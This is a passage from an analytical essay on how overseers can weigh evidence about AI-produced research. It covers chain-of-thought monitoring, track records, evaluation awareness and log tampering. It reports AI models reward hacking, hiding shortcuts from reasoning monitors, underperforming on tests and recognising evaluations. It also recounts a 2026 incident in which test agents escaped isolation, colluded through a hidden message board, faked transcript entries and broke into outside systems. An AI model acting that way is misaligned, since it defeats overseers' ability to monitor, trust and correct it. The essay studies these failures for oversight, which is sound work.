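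Other measurements are less encouraging. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, it had evidently used it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained a model in six settings where it could earn reward by cheating in an obvious way. It learned to cheat almost every time, but in five settings it mentioned the cheat in less than 2% of its reasoning traces.

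These results seem to differ so much partly because some behaviours take more thinking than others. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) by making the bad behaviour too complicated for models to carry out without writing down intermediate steps. The models then tended to reveal what they were doing and needed a lot of help to hide it from a monitor. Later in 2025, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that longer traces generally made a model's behaviour easier to predict, though no model was perfectly transparent.

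If this explanation is right, an overseer can rely on traces more to detect elaborate plans than to detect small dishonest choices. A model would probably have to think at length to sabotage a month of research without leaving signs, but it could round a number in the convenient direction or leave out a failed run without writing down any reasoning about it. Elaborate sabotage is more dangerous, but small dishonest choices could do more to spoil a safety assessment that depends on hundreds of small judgements. A more capable model might also manage longer plans without writing them down.

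Traces would be worse evidence if a model could choose what to put in them. The CoTControl benchmark measures how well models can control their reasoning traces. According to Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has the most control of any current model, and nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet. An overseer should treat a clean trace from such a model as weaker evidence, even though being able to control a trace doesn't mean the model uses that ability to deceive.

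### What happens when developers train on the trace

If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by cheating without writing about it. When Baker and colleagues applied this kind of penalty, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating at a high rate.

Google later did something similar by accident. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's reasoning. According to the results Cheng quotes, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning during training, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

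If the features in the solutions are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, openly discussed shortcuts fell by only about 10%, and silent ones roughly quadrupled. Someone who counted only the words would have thought the problem had more than halved. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, though it compares only two small runs.

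The trace also became weaker evidence of honest work during training. Suppose the model never mentions a shortcut when it hasn't taken one. Honest work would then always produce a trace with no mention of a shortcut. At the start of training, dishonest work had an 11.2% chance of producing such a trace, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 8.9 in favour of honest work. By the end, that chance was 36.4% and the ratio was only about 2.7. With enough training, the ratio could approach 1.

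Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The drawback of this policy is that the developer has to leave some undesirable reasoning alone to keep it visible. The policy also may not be enough to keep it visible, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer. Training a model to give answers that hide a shortcut might also teach it to hide the shortcut in its reasoning.

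This advice is compatible with rewarding good steps, because Ought, Uesato and Lightman wanted to reward steps that a judge could check. The validity of a proof step doesn't depend on why the model wrote it, so the developer loses little by training on it. A sentence such as "I'll skip this test because nobody will notice" is useful only as a sign of what the model is doing, and training against it removes the sign without necessarily changing the behaviour. Developers could ask for a separate written argument, reward its steps, and not train on the private reasoning. But if the judge can't tell whether a step is valid, rewarding it has the same problem as rewarding any other convincing text.

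### Reading the model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is computing from its internal activity. In principle, this could reveal a motive that the model hides in both its actions and its reasoning. Anthropic used such a method when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model often recognised that it was being tested, and its good behaviour might have depended on that. When the researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with noticing that a situation was artificial, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests, which transcripts of its ordinary behaviour couldn't have shown.

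In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that it has proved difficult to explain completely how a model produces its answers, as many researchers had long hoped to do, and that the company's interpretability team will concentrate on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text is going better. Tools for this take the numbers from some point in the model's processing and produce a description, for example that the model is thinking about how its answer will be graded. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

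A tool can be useful for monitoring without being good enough to rely on. Suppose 100 out of a million answers involve deliberate deception, and a monitor flags 80% of these and 1% of the rest. A flag is then strong evidence of deception, with a likelihood ratio of 80. But the monitor flags 80 deceptive answers and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. It still narrows a million answers down to about 10,000 that somebody can examine by other means. It also misses 20 deceptive answers, which is a serious problem if the overseer has no other defence.

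The translation can also be wrong. Another language model usually writes the description, and it may produce a plausible sentence that doesn't match the numbers. Researchers can test this translator on models trained to hide a known fact or goal, but a hidden goal that arises in ordinary training may look different inside the model. And if developers trained models to pass the monitor's checks, the models might learn to keep the same goals in a form the monitor can't read, just as they learned to leave shortcuts out of their reasoning.

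### What the checks cost, and who reads the record

AI systems can now produce papers faster than people can check them. FARS took about 17 days to write its 166 papers, and the 55 reviewers took about three weeks to review 140 of them. Most of those 140 got only one or two reviews. The FARS papers cost about $1,120 each on average, but *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the lowest cost of a fully automated paper at about $15. It concludes that AI often produces plausible research faster than it can show that the research is correct.

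Computing costs are easier to control than the cost of reviewers' time. Even if rerunning a paper's experiments cost as much as producing the whole paper, rerunning 20 of the 200 FARS papers would add only about $22,400 to the $224,000 cost of producing all 200. Preparing for the rerun may be the bigger obstacle, and it forced Shen and colleagues to exclude almost half of their projects. An overseer can avoid most of this preparation by requiring the producer to submit the data, the trained models and a working script with every result, and by not counting results that lack them.

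A sceptic could reply that none of this avoids the original problem, because the overseer also has to read and judge the record of the process. That record may be thousands of times longer than the paper, and an overseer who couldn't find the fault in 20 pages may not find it in a million lines of code and logs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends recording an agent's inputs, actions and outputs in detail, but warns that it is difficult to form an accurate picture of such a log.

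A record of how the work was done often lets an overseer ask easier questions. An expert may need weeks to judge whether a method works in general, but checking whether the results file contains the number in the paper takes a minute. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a record helps in *DiscoveryAgent*. Their research system saves every step with the question it was meant to answer, a short report and the code. They took 50 claims from the system's final account of a project, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked an AI auditor to find the altered ones. They scored the auditor from 0 to 1, penalizing both missed alterations and false alarms. It scored 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with only the report.

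How the record is organised also matters. The auditors did worse on the records of two other research systems, even though those records usually contained the evidence. In one test, a report had dropped a warning that the system had chosen and evaluated its model on the same data. All three auditors missed this because the relevant evidence was scattered across several experiments.

People benefited too. Eight reviewers had an hour to find planted errors in a paper by DiscoveryAgent. The four who had only the paper and the code found an average of 0.25 errors each, while the four who could also question an AI auditor with access to the full record found an average of 3.5. The groups were tiny, and the second had both the record and an assistant, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. In another session, an auditor discovered that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data it had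 been told to avoid. The researchers traced the download to one round of work, restored the state saved before that round, and reran the later rounds with stricter controls.

In the experiments with altered claims, however, the record was accurate and only the report was wrong, so the auditor mostly had to look things up. Queen and colleagues point out that they measured how well auditors find errors in research records, not whether the science was correct. A poorly designed experiment can still have an accurate record. The FARS reviewers had complete records and still had to use judgement about design. They described design problems in 64 reviews but recorded any violation in only 22 of them.

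Giving the record to an AI auditor also moves some of the problem to the auditor. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) raises the question of who audits the auditor. An auditor built on the same model as the producer may overlook the same faults. But an overseer can require the auditor to cite the line of code or log entry behind each accusation, which a person can then look up. This works only for the faults the auditor reports, so the overseer still needs planted errors to estimate how many faults the auditor misses.

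## Past performance on tasks that could be checked

An AI auditor's results on planted errors across many reports form the kind of track record that Goldman recommends to novices. But how could a novice who can't judge claims in an expert's field know which of the expert's past claims were right?

Novices can check some expert claims by waiting. In Goldman's example, an astronomer predicts an eclipse, and anyone in Santa Fe can see on the day whether it happens. A novice who sees several such predictions come true can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that the astronomer has some special way of knowing. Repairs give the same kind of evidence, since a customer who doesn't know why an air conditioner stopped can still notice that it runs again after the mechanic's visit.

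Luck is a poor explanation for success when there are many possible answers. Someone who guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten yes-or-no questions right. If only one of 10,000 drugs would cure a patient, a doctor is even less likely to name it with a single guess. Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally find out an expert's track record. A juror, for example, can't research the past results of two rival expert witnesses.

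An overseer can build a record of a model's past performance on several kinds of work that can be checked. The model can forecast events or predict whether a published experiment will replicate. It can also answer research questions that people settled only after its training data end. The overseer has to make sure that the model can't look up the results, and should save its answers before anyone compares them with the truth. Conceptual research allows no such record because, as Carlsmith notes, people never get to see the answer.

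### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an AI system has done n tasks without a failure. If it fails on each task independently with probability p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still gives a clean record at least a 5% chance is the solution of:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

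p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 300 checked tasks without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, with 95% confidence. A system with a failure rate of 1% or more would get through 300 tasks without a failure less than 5% of the time. A single failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

A 1% bound on the failure rate may be good enough for meeting summaries, but a system that does 10,000 tasks a day could meet it and still fail 100 times a day. To show that failures happen less than once in a million tasks, an overseer would need about three million checked tasks with no failures.

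The bound also covers only tasks drawn from the same distribution as the tested ones. If a system always succeeds on short programs and always fails on long ones, a test of 300 short programs will produce a perfect record. The trials also need to be independent, since 300 versions of one puzzle may give little more evidence than one. An overseer can only build the record from tasks with checkable answers, so the bound doesn't cover tasks without them, however long the record gets.

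### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

An overseer who still wants to rely on the record needs to know how the system generalises, meaning how it behaves on tasks unlike those it has been trained or tested on. Carlsmith suggests studying this on tasks where people can still check the answers. If they can mark physics problems of difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would be some evidence that the model will also do well on level 3. Another possibility is to train a model to imitate a trusted researcher so closely that people would trust it to act like that researcher on questions they can't check. Carlsmith considers it a very open question whether this would work.

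However, besides being harder than level 2, level 3 is the first level at which the judges can't recognise a wrong answer. A model that tries to be right and one that tries to satisfy the judges could have identical records on levels 1 and 2, and differ only on level 3.

Ajeya Cotra, in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), illustrates this kind of ambiguity with invented objects called thneebs. Every thneeb in the training pictures is red and has the same shape. If people then had to choose between a red object of another shape and an object of the right shape in another colour, they would usually pick the second as the thneeb. A neural network would probably pick the red one. Choosing by shape and choosing by colour both give perfect scores on the training pictures, so a longer record on similar pictures can't show which rule the network learned.

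Bowkis and colleagues make a more general objection. They distinguish the true task from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to train for. In their example, the true task is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is predicting the results of existing honesty tests. An agent that gets good at the proxy may learn a lot about why models behave as they do. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, it is learning to predict bad measurements. Directly measuring how well its skill carries over to the true task requires a way to judge that task, which the overseer lacked to begin with.

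They see two possible solutions. Researchers could understand generalisation well enough to predict it, or get better at judging the true task, for example by dividing it into parts that are easier to judge, though some parts would still be hard to judge.

The objection shows that an overseer can't validate the step to level 3, but success on level 2 is still some evidence of reliability. A model that fails on level 2 will probably fail on level 3, and one that succeeds has passed a test that many unreliable models would fail. But nobody knows the likelihood ratio, because nobody has seen how often models that succeed on level 2 go wrong on level 3.

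### Practising on finished research

Researchers could try to estimate that ratio in cases where somebody knows the answer but the judge doesn't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of such cases. One is work that an expert can judge easily and a non-expert can't, so that the non-expert plays the overseer and the expert marks the result. The other is recently finished research, which they propose using in several experiments:

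- Give an agent the notes, code and meeting records of a finished project up to some point, and compare how well it continues the project with how well people do.
- Train agents on different proxies and see which proxy leads to the best results on finished research. Older models have seen less of the literature, so researchers could test them on more finished projects.
- Ask non-experts to solve finished problems with help from agents, and vary how the teams divide and review the work.

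These proposals have no results yet. Finished research is also a biased sample, because researchers usually count a question as settled only when they can recognise the answer, and they may not be able to recognise the answer to whether a new AI system is scheming. Failure on finished research would therefore be a strong reason not to trust an agent with a safety assessment, but success would be a weaker reason to trust it.

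A smaller version of this test already exists. Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable faults in AI models, such as deception. The agents' best methods beat ideas from experienced researchers on the benchmarks. They also still worked in a separate audit that used longer conversations, and on a model 4.5 times as large. This is good evidence that the agents hadn't merely found tricks that suited one benchmark. But people could measure success in the new settings too, so the results show little about work whose success nobody can measure.

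### The heir who has to hire an adult

A system may also do well on checkable tasks because it detects that somebody is checking. Cotra illustrates this worry with an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult. The child has to hire someone to run the company and make the decisions a parent would make. The child has no CVs or references to go on and must choose using an interview or work trial that the child designs.

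Cotra imagines three kinds of applicant. Saints want to look after the child's long-term interests. Sycophants do whatever makes the child happy now or fits the letter of the instructions. Schemers want the company's money and power for their own purposes. If the child asked each applicant to explain a business strategy, the child would choose the one that sounds best to an eight-year-old. If the child instead picked whoever makes decisions most like the child's own, the company would get either a chief executive with the judgement of an eight-year-old or a Schemer pretending to have it.

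The most promising idea is to let each applicant run the company for a while and hire the one who gets the best results. Even this can fail, because a Schemer who wants the job has every reason to do it well until the trial ends. If Saints and Schemers each pass the trial 95% of the time, passing has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't help tell them apart. The trial will still screen out people who can't run a company. A record of success is much better evidence of ability than of motive, because someone who only pretends to have a skill can't produce the results it requires.

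The 3/n bound fails here for the same reason. A Schemer might behave well on all 300 trial days and misbehave on every important day afterwards. The trial days can look exactly like the later ones to the child but differ in the one respect that matters to the Schemer.

Cotra says the analogy isn't perfect, and that optimists find it too anthropomorphic because they doubt AI models will have long-term goals. Unlike the child, developers can run the same model thousands of times, look at its internal activity and disguise their tests. Disguised tests could be very effective, because a Schemer has to know when the trial is over.

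### Whether models recognise tests

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed AI models records of tests and of real use, and asked which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. A model that can answer this question when asked may not think of it while working, so other researchers search models' reasoning for remarks about being tested.

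How often a model identifies tests when asked and how often it mentions them unprompted can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK's AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and the newer Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. But the share of cases in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who counted only the unprompted remarks would have concluded that test awareness had fallen by about four-fifths.

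Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model because the model so often said it was being tested. In their own study of six open models, an AI judge found no sign of such remarks in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. Yet a simple probe of each model's internal activity could tell test questions from real users' requests better than chance. The probe may partly have picked up differences in style between the two. Its score for a question had almost no relation to whether the model mentioned a test.

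To test whether such methods can detect silent recognition, researchers need a model whose recognition they can see. Donnelly and colleagues made one by training Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add a section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it to stop discussing tests in its reasoning while still adding the sign.

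When a system prompt identified the model as one of the invented models, it added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on a well-known multiple-choice exam, but for only 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test. It also added the sign for 14.8% of real users' conversations, so it mistook ordinary conversations for tests more often than it identified HarmBench as one. When the prompt announced an evaluation, the model added the sign to 94.3% of its HarmBench answers.

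Donnelly and colleagues then tried ten probes and two other families of methods for reading a model's internal activity. None reliably identified the answers that would carry the sign, although the model seemed to rely on obvious cues. Overseers therefore have no dependable way yet to measure what share of tests a model silently recognises.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test doesn't make a model's track record less reliable if the model behaves the same either way. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test.

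In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues edited models' reasoning to add or remove the thought that the models were being tested. Models took fewer covert actions when the thought was added and more when it was removed. The same year, Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem changed models' internal activity directly, which altered how readily the models complied with harmful requests. The size and direction of the effect varied between models. Donnelly and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which similar edits to the reasoning of open models had at most small effects on their answers.

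In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026), models that were told they were being evaluated distorted information less and took risky actions less often, but were slightly more likely to underperform. A model that underperforms on a test of dangerous abilities can look safe when its developer has only underestimated what it can do. Mentioning that somebody would check the work had no consistent effect on whether models distorted information.

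A clean record is weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves on 2% of tasks when it thinks nobody is testing it, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognised no tests, it would have only a 0.2% chance of passing all 300. If it recognised 90% of them, the chance would be about 55%. The 300 tests would then provide only as much evidence about its behaviour outside tests as about 30 unrecognised ones, and the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour there would be about 10% instead of 1%.

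An overseer can reduce the problem by building the record from random audits of real work, where there is no special test to recognise. But this works only if the overseer can tolerate discovering a failure after it happens. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls the hardest case "generalization without room for mistakes", because developers can't safely test whether a system would turn down a real chance to do catastrophic harm.

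### How well people learn from a record

Even a sound record helps only if people use it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. After answering alone, each person discussed five of the questions with an advisor and could change their answers. The advisor was usually an AI model told to argue for a particular answer, using false statements if necessary. The advisor built up a record in the first four conversations and always disagreed with the person in the fifth.

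In the first experiment, people learned the right answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% adopted the advisor's answer if it had been right all four times before, and 61% still did if it had been wrong all four times. Someone who had no idea how accurate an advisor was before seeing it fail four times in a row should give it about a 1 in 6 chance of being right next time. With only two options, it usually makes sense to pick the one the advisor didn't choose.

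In the second experiment, nobody learned the right answers, and the advisor's record made no difference. People adopted the final answer 90% of the time when it came from the advisor that had always been right and 89% of the time when it came from the one that had always been wrong.

A third experiment, with 420 students, used a harder final question. The advisor argued for a wrong answer to the question that the student had got right with the most confidence. These are the shares who gave in after a conversation:

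| Advisor's record | Students learned the right answers | Students didn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right four times | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong four times | 21% | 48% |

The difference in the last column could easily be chance. The 67% suggests that people learn from good records, but also that good records can mislead them. Four honest answers made it much easier for the advisor to talk students out of something they knew, which is the effect one of Cotra's Schemers would want.

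In the earlier conversations of the third experiment, when the advisor disagreed with students who got no feedback, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. These students rejected many of the false answers but didn't go on to trust the advisor less. An overseer could avoid this by writing down each disagreement, settling some of them independently and keeping a tally of the results.

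The fourth experiment compared AI advisors with human ones and gave everyone feedback. In the first conversation, before the advisors had a record, people who disagreed with the advisor switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was an AI and 50% if it was a person. The AI's final success rate was 90% with a perfect record and 55% with a record that was half right. For human advisors the rates were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be chance. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisors tends to start high and fall when people see mistakes, instead of building up from nothing.

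Most of the participants were psychology students with little at stake, and the questions were ones people often get wrong. Professional overseers should do better, particularly with written records. But overseers of work that nobody can check are in the same position as the students who never learned the answers.

### Trusting a record too soon

A group can misuse records even when everybody can see them and nobody misjudges them. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated scientists who each toss the same biased coin and try to work out its bias. They predict each toss, and everyone can see how accurate the others' predictions have been. In one version they learn only from their own tosses, and in another they also move their opinions towards those of the scientists with the best records.

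In the simulation, listening to the best performers made the group less accurate on average and weakened the link between a scientist's accuracy and how much others relied on them. Early records depend heavily on luck. If 100 people guess the answers to five yes-or-no questions, about three will get all five right. The lucky scientists' opinions spread before the records were informative. After that, everyone's predictions were so similar that even long records barely distinguished better scientists from worse ones.

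When Huang made the scientists wait for 50 tosses before listening to anyone, they became much more accurate once they started listening. Having half of them choose at random whom to listen to helped less. The model is very simple, and Huang notes that a similar one by Bruner and Holman gave much more hopeful results, partly because its scientists were slow to learn whom to consult.

Waiting for a long record may be hard with AI systems. An overseer who can check five results a week needs 60 weeks to check 300. By then the developer may have replaced the model, and the old record will apply to the new one only as far as the two behave alike.

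## What happens when the system can shape the circumstances

The calculations so far mostly assume that the facts about a piece of work stay fixed while an overseer examines them. But a capable AI system may be able to change them, for example by editing a log or by agreeing on an answer in advance with the system that reviews its work. An overseer can therefore ask how much harder a circumstance is for a bad producer to bring about than for a good one, and whether the producer can alter the circumstance or the record of it.

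Suppose an honest system leaves a clean log 95% of the time, and a dishonest system that can't touch its log leaves a clean one 5% of the time. A clean log then has a likelihood ratio of 19 in favour of honesty. Now suppose a dishonest system has a chance f of making an incriminating log look clean. If g is the chance of a clean log from a good producer, and b is the chance from a bad one that doesn't tamper, the ratio becomes:

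g / (b + (1 − b)f)

If f is 10%, the ratio falls from 19 to about 6.6, and if f is 50%, it falls to about 1.8. If tampering always works, the ratio is 0.95, so a clean log is very slight evidence of dishonesty, because honest systems sometimes leave untidy logs. The denominator is never smaller than f, so the ratio can never exceed 1/f. For example, if a bad producer has a 10% chance of faking a circumstance, the ratio for that circumstance can't be above 10.

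Some circumstances are hard to fake even with full access. A dishonest system can write any number in its report, but it can't easily make a rerun on somebody else's computer produce a false number. A log entry is easy to fake, so an overseer can trust it only if the system can't access the log.

| Check | How much harder is it for a bad producer? | How could the producer alter it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
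| Origin | Much harder, since a model can't change which base model or data it came from | By editing the record of its origin |
| Incentives | Much harder for past training, which was over before the work began | By influencing how people or programs score it from now on |
| Agreement | Hard with unrelated reviewers, easy with copies of itself | By communicating with the reviewers, or guessing what they will answer |
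| Process | Hard if someone reruns the work, easy if someone only reads the log | By writing to the log, or leaving things out of it |
| Track record | Hard for an incompetent producer, easy for a competent one with bad motives | By recognising tests, or changing the scores |

### Pleasing a judge and scheming against one

How much a producer will try to alter the circumstances depends on its goal. A model that merely learned to please does whatever tends to earn approval. A scheming model seeks approval only to reach its hidden objective. Either might leave a failed experiment out of its report.

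A model that learned to please graders has a reason to falsify only what it predicts will affect its score. If a grader reads the report but never opens the raw logs, the logs are probably accurate even when the report isn't. An overseer can therefore learn a lot about such a model, even months later, from records that nobody used in training.

A schemer has a reason to falsify any record that could expose it, no matter who might read it or when. It may also do excellent work for a long time, so that there is nothing to falsify. An overseer can rely only on circumstances that the schemer can't reach or can't fake.

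This difference suggests that the two can be told apart by looking at whom a system tries to deceive. A system that falsifies only what the grader reads is probably trying to please the grader. This method works only on attempts that somebody notices, so it reveals less about a system that hides them well.

### Four checks and one log

Suppose an overseer starts with even odds that a piece of work is sound, and then finds four favourable circumstances. Each is four times as likely if the work is sound as if it isn't. If they are independent, the overseer can multiply the ratios:

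4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256

The odds are now 256 to 1, or 99.6%, but all four checks may depend on the same log. The log might record which model did the work, the commands it ran and the results of its earlier tasks, and a second AI system might have approved the work after reading that log. An error in the log could then make all four checks look favourable at once, and together they may provide no more evidence than one of them, which gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. If the producer can write whatever it likes in the log, a bad producer will make sure that its work passes all four checks, so passing them leaves the odds even.

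The overseer usually doesn't know whether the producer can alter the log. Even a small doubt about the log limits how much all the checks can show together, as with the ten papers that shared one assumption. If sound work always passes the checks, and there is a 1% chance that a bad producer controls the log, the ratio falls from 256 to about 72. Halving that chance would help more than adding a fifth check. The overseer can find such dependence by listing the files, machines and people each check relies on and seeing which appear more than once.

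### Agents that were supposed to be alone

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An internal model that OpenAI hadn't planned to release did most of this.

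METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mostly covers July 7 to 13. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to leave messages in a shared software service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

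Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test, and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts to see how they got each answer. Hundreds of them therefore worked on making a cheat look legitimate, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. This work gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check.

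Some agents learned to make a transcript show one action when they had taken another. METR found such false entries in about 7% of some 1,300 transcripts. All the false entries it found were small trials that were easy to spot. Agents also changed some local logs, but METR saw no successful change to the main transcripts in that week. The intrusion into OpenAI's own systems later went further, and by July 19, according to OpenAI, agents had gained full administrator access to a research cluster that supported its virtual machines.

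People at OpenAI had taken several circumstances for granted:

- They assumed that separate agents were working separately. Anyone who treated agreement between these agents as independent confirmation would have been wrong.
- They assumed that a transcript showed what an agent had done.
- They assumed that agents couldn't take over OpenAI's own research systems. A track record is worth little if the producer can change how its tests run or how they are scored.
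- They relied on monitoring that wasn't switched on. OpenAI monitored models' reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.
- They assumed that a warning would reach someone who could act on it. One team had noticed an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet, in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 didn't know how much this mattered. Their repairs happened to wipe the message board, the tests resumed, and by July 8 the agents had built another.

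Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. But not all of these assumptions were careless. OpenAI had tested the barrier around the agents, and they got through it by combining previously unknown flaws. A circumstance that one model can't forge may be easy for the next, so overseers need to repeat the test with each new model.

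The transcripts look more like the work of a model that had learned to please than one that was scheming. In the cases METR saw, agents that explained why they wanted to falsify a transcript always said it was to fool the automated scorer. They showed no interest in disguising their written reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the same investigation, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In one of the worst cases, an agent proposed a malicious change to software and described it misleadingly.

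This explanation doesn't fit so well with the behaviour of some agents, which risked failing their own tasks, or deliberately ended their own runs, to collect information that would help the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication came from training in which agents were supposed to cooperate, and that training may also explain the sacrifices. Whatever the explanation, a model can evidently undermine the records its overseers depend on without scheming.

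### A suspect among the investigators

METR's researchers had six days at OpenAI to study transcripts that were often millions of words long, so they had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model responsible for about 5% of the activity in the incident. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR didn't notice any lies in it, but says it isn't confident that it would have caught them.

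METR noticed that the AI analysts tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One analyst described the malicious software change without making clear that it was deceptive. METR asked another to review the case, and the reviewer suggested that the first analyst might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved the change. An overseer has little reason for confidence when two models agree in this way.

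The records had weaknesses too. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents had gained access that could have let them edit it. METR thinks they probably didn't, because it saw no successful attempt in the transcripts and the agents had little reason to try.

METR used the board to check whether it had received transcripts from all the relevant agents. It picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. To defeat this check, someone would have had to remove an agent from both the board and the transcripts. But OpenAI supplied both, so the check protects better against accidental gaps or tampering by agents than against a company determined to hide something.

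### Whether judging experts takes expertise

METR's staff understood these systems well and still couldn't settle how far to trust some of the evidence. Someone with less knowledge would find it harder. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that this difficulty affects all of Goldman's advice to novices, because following it well takes expertise they lack.

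For example, a novice deciding how much weight to give a consensus has to know whether the experts rely on each other too much. Scientists rightly rely on each other all the time, and only someone with detailed knowledge of the field can tell when they do so excessively. To allow for bias, the novice has to compare the experts' biases, but climate scientists and climate sceptics accuse each other of having a financial interest. Even track records can be hard to interpret. If new brake pads work well, that shows the mechanic is good at fitting them, but not that the old ones needed replacing.

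Levy compares the novice to an expert who judges questions in someone else's field, a practice philosophers call epistemic trespassing. If a virologist can't reliably judge whether a lockdown's benefits outweigh its costs, a novice is unlikely to do better at deciding which economist to believe about it.

He still sees a use for Goldman's criteria, which people apply to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university will tend to trust the experts it employs, just as someone who trusts an unreliable news channel will tend to trust the experts it invites. Both are paying attention to credentials, but the criteria help only people who already trust reliable institutions.

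Guerrero points out that expertise and sincerity are separate. Degrees, licences and peer review can show that a person is an expert, but they reveal little about whether that person is being honest on a particular occasion. Agreement among experts is evidence of honesty only if they don't all have the same incentives. By this standard, agreement among AI models that one company trained to win the same kind of approval would be poor evidence of honesty, even if the models made different mistakes.

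He also thinks people overrate disclosing interests, because almost every expert has some. METR's report is unusually open about them. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR also writes that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that while drafting it was aware that it might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It stands by its conclusions. Readers can learn from these disclosures that METR had some reason to be gentle, but they can't tell whether it was.

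Guerrero's remedies change the situation instead of asking the listener to judge better. One is to give the expert a stake in the result. He mentions a story about Chinese airline officials who were responsible for protecting the airline's computers from the millennium bug and were on a plane as the year 2000 began. It's hard to see an equivalent for an AI model that loses nothing if its advice is bad. Another remedy is to pick experts at random from a register, so that nobody can choose only the ones who will give the answer they want. That would be easy to copy for AI work, since an overseer can draw reviewers at random from several suppliers after the work is finished.

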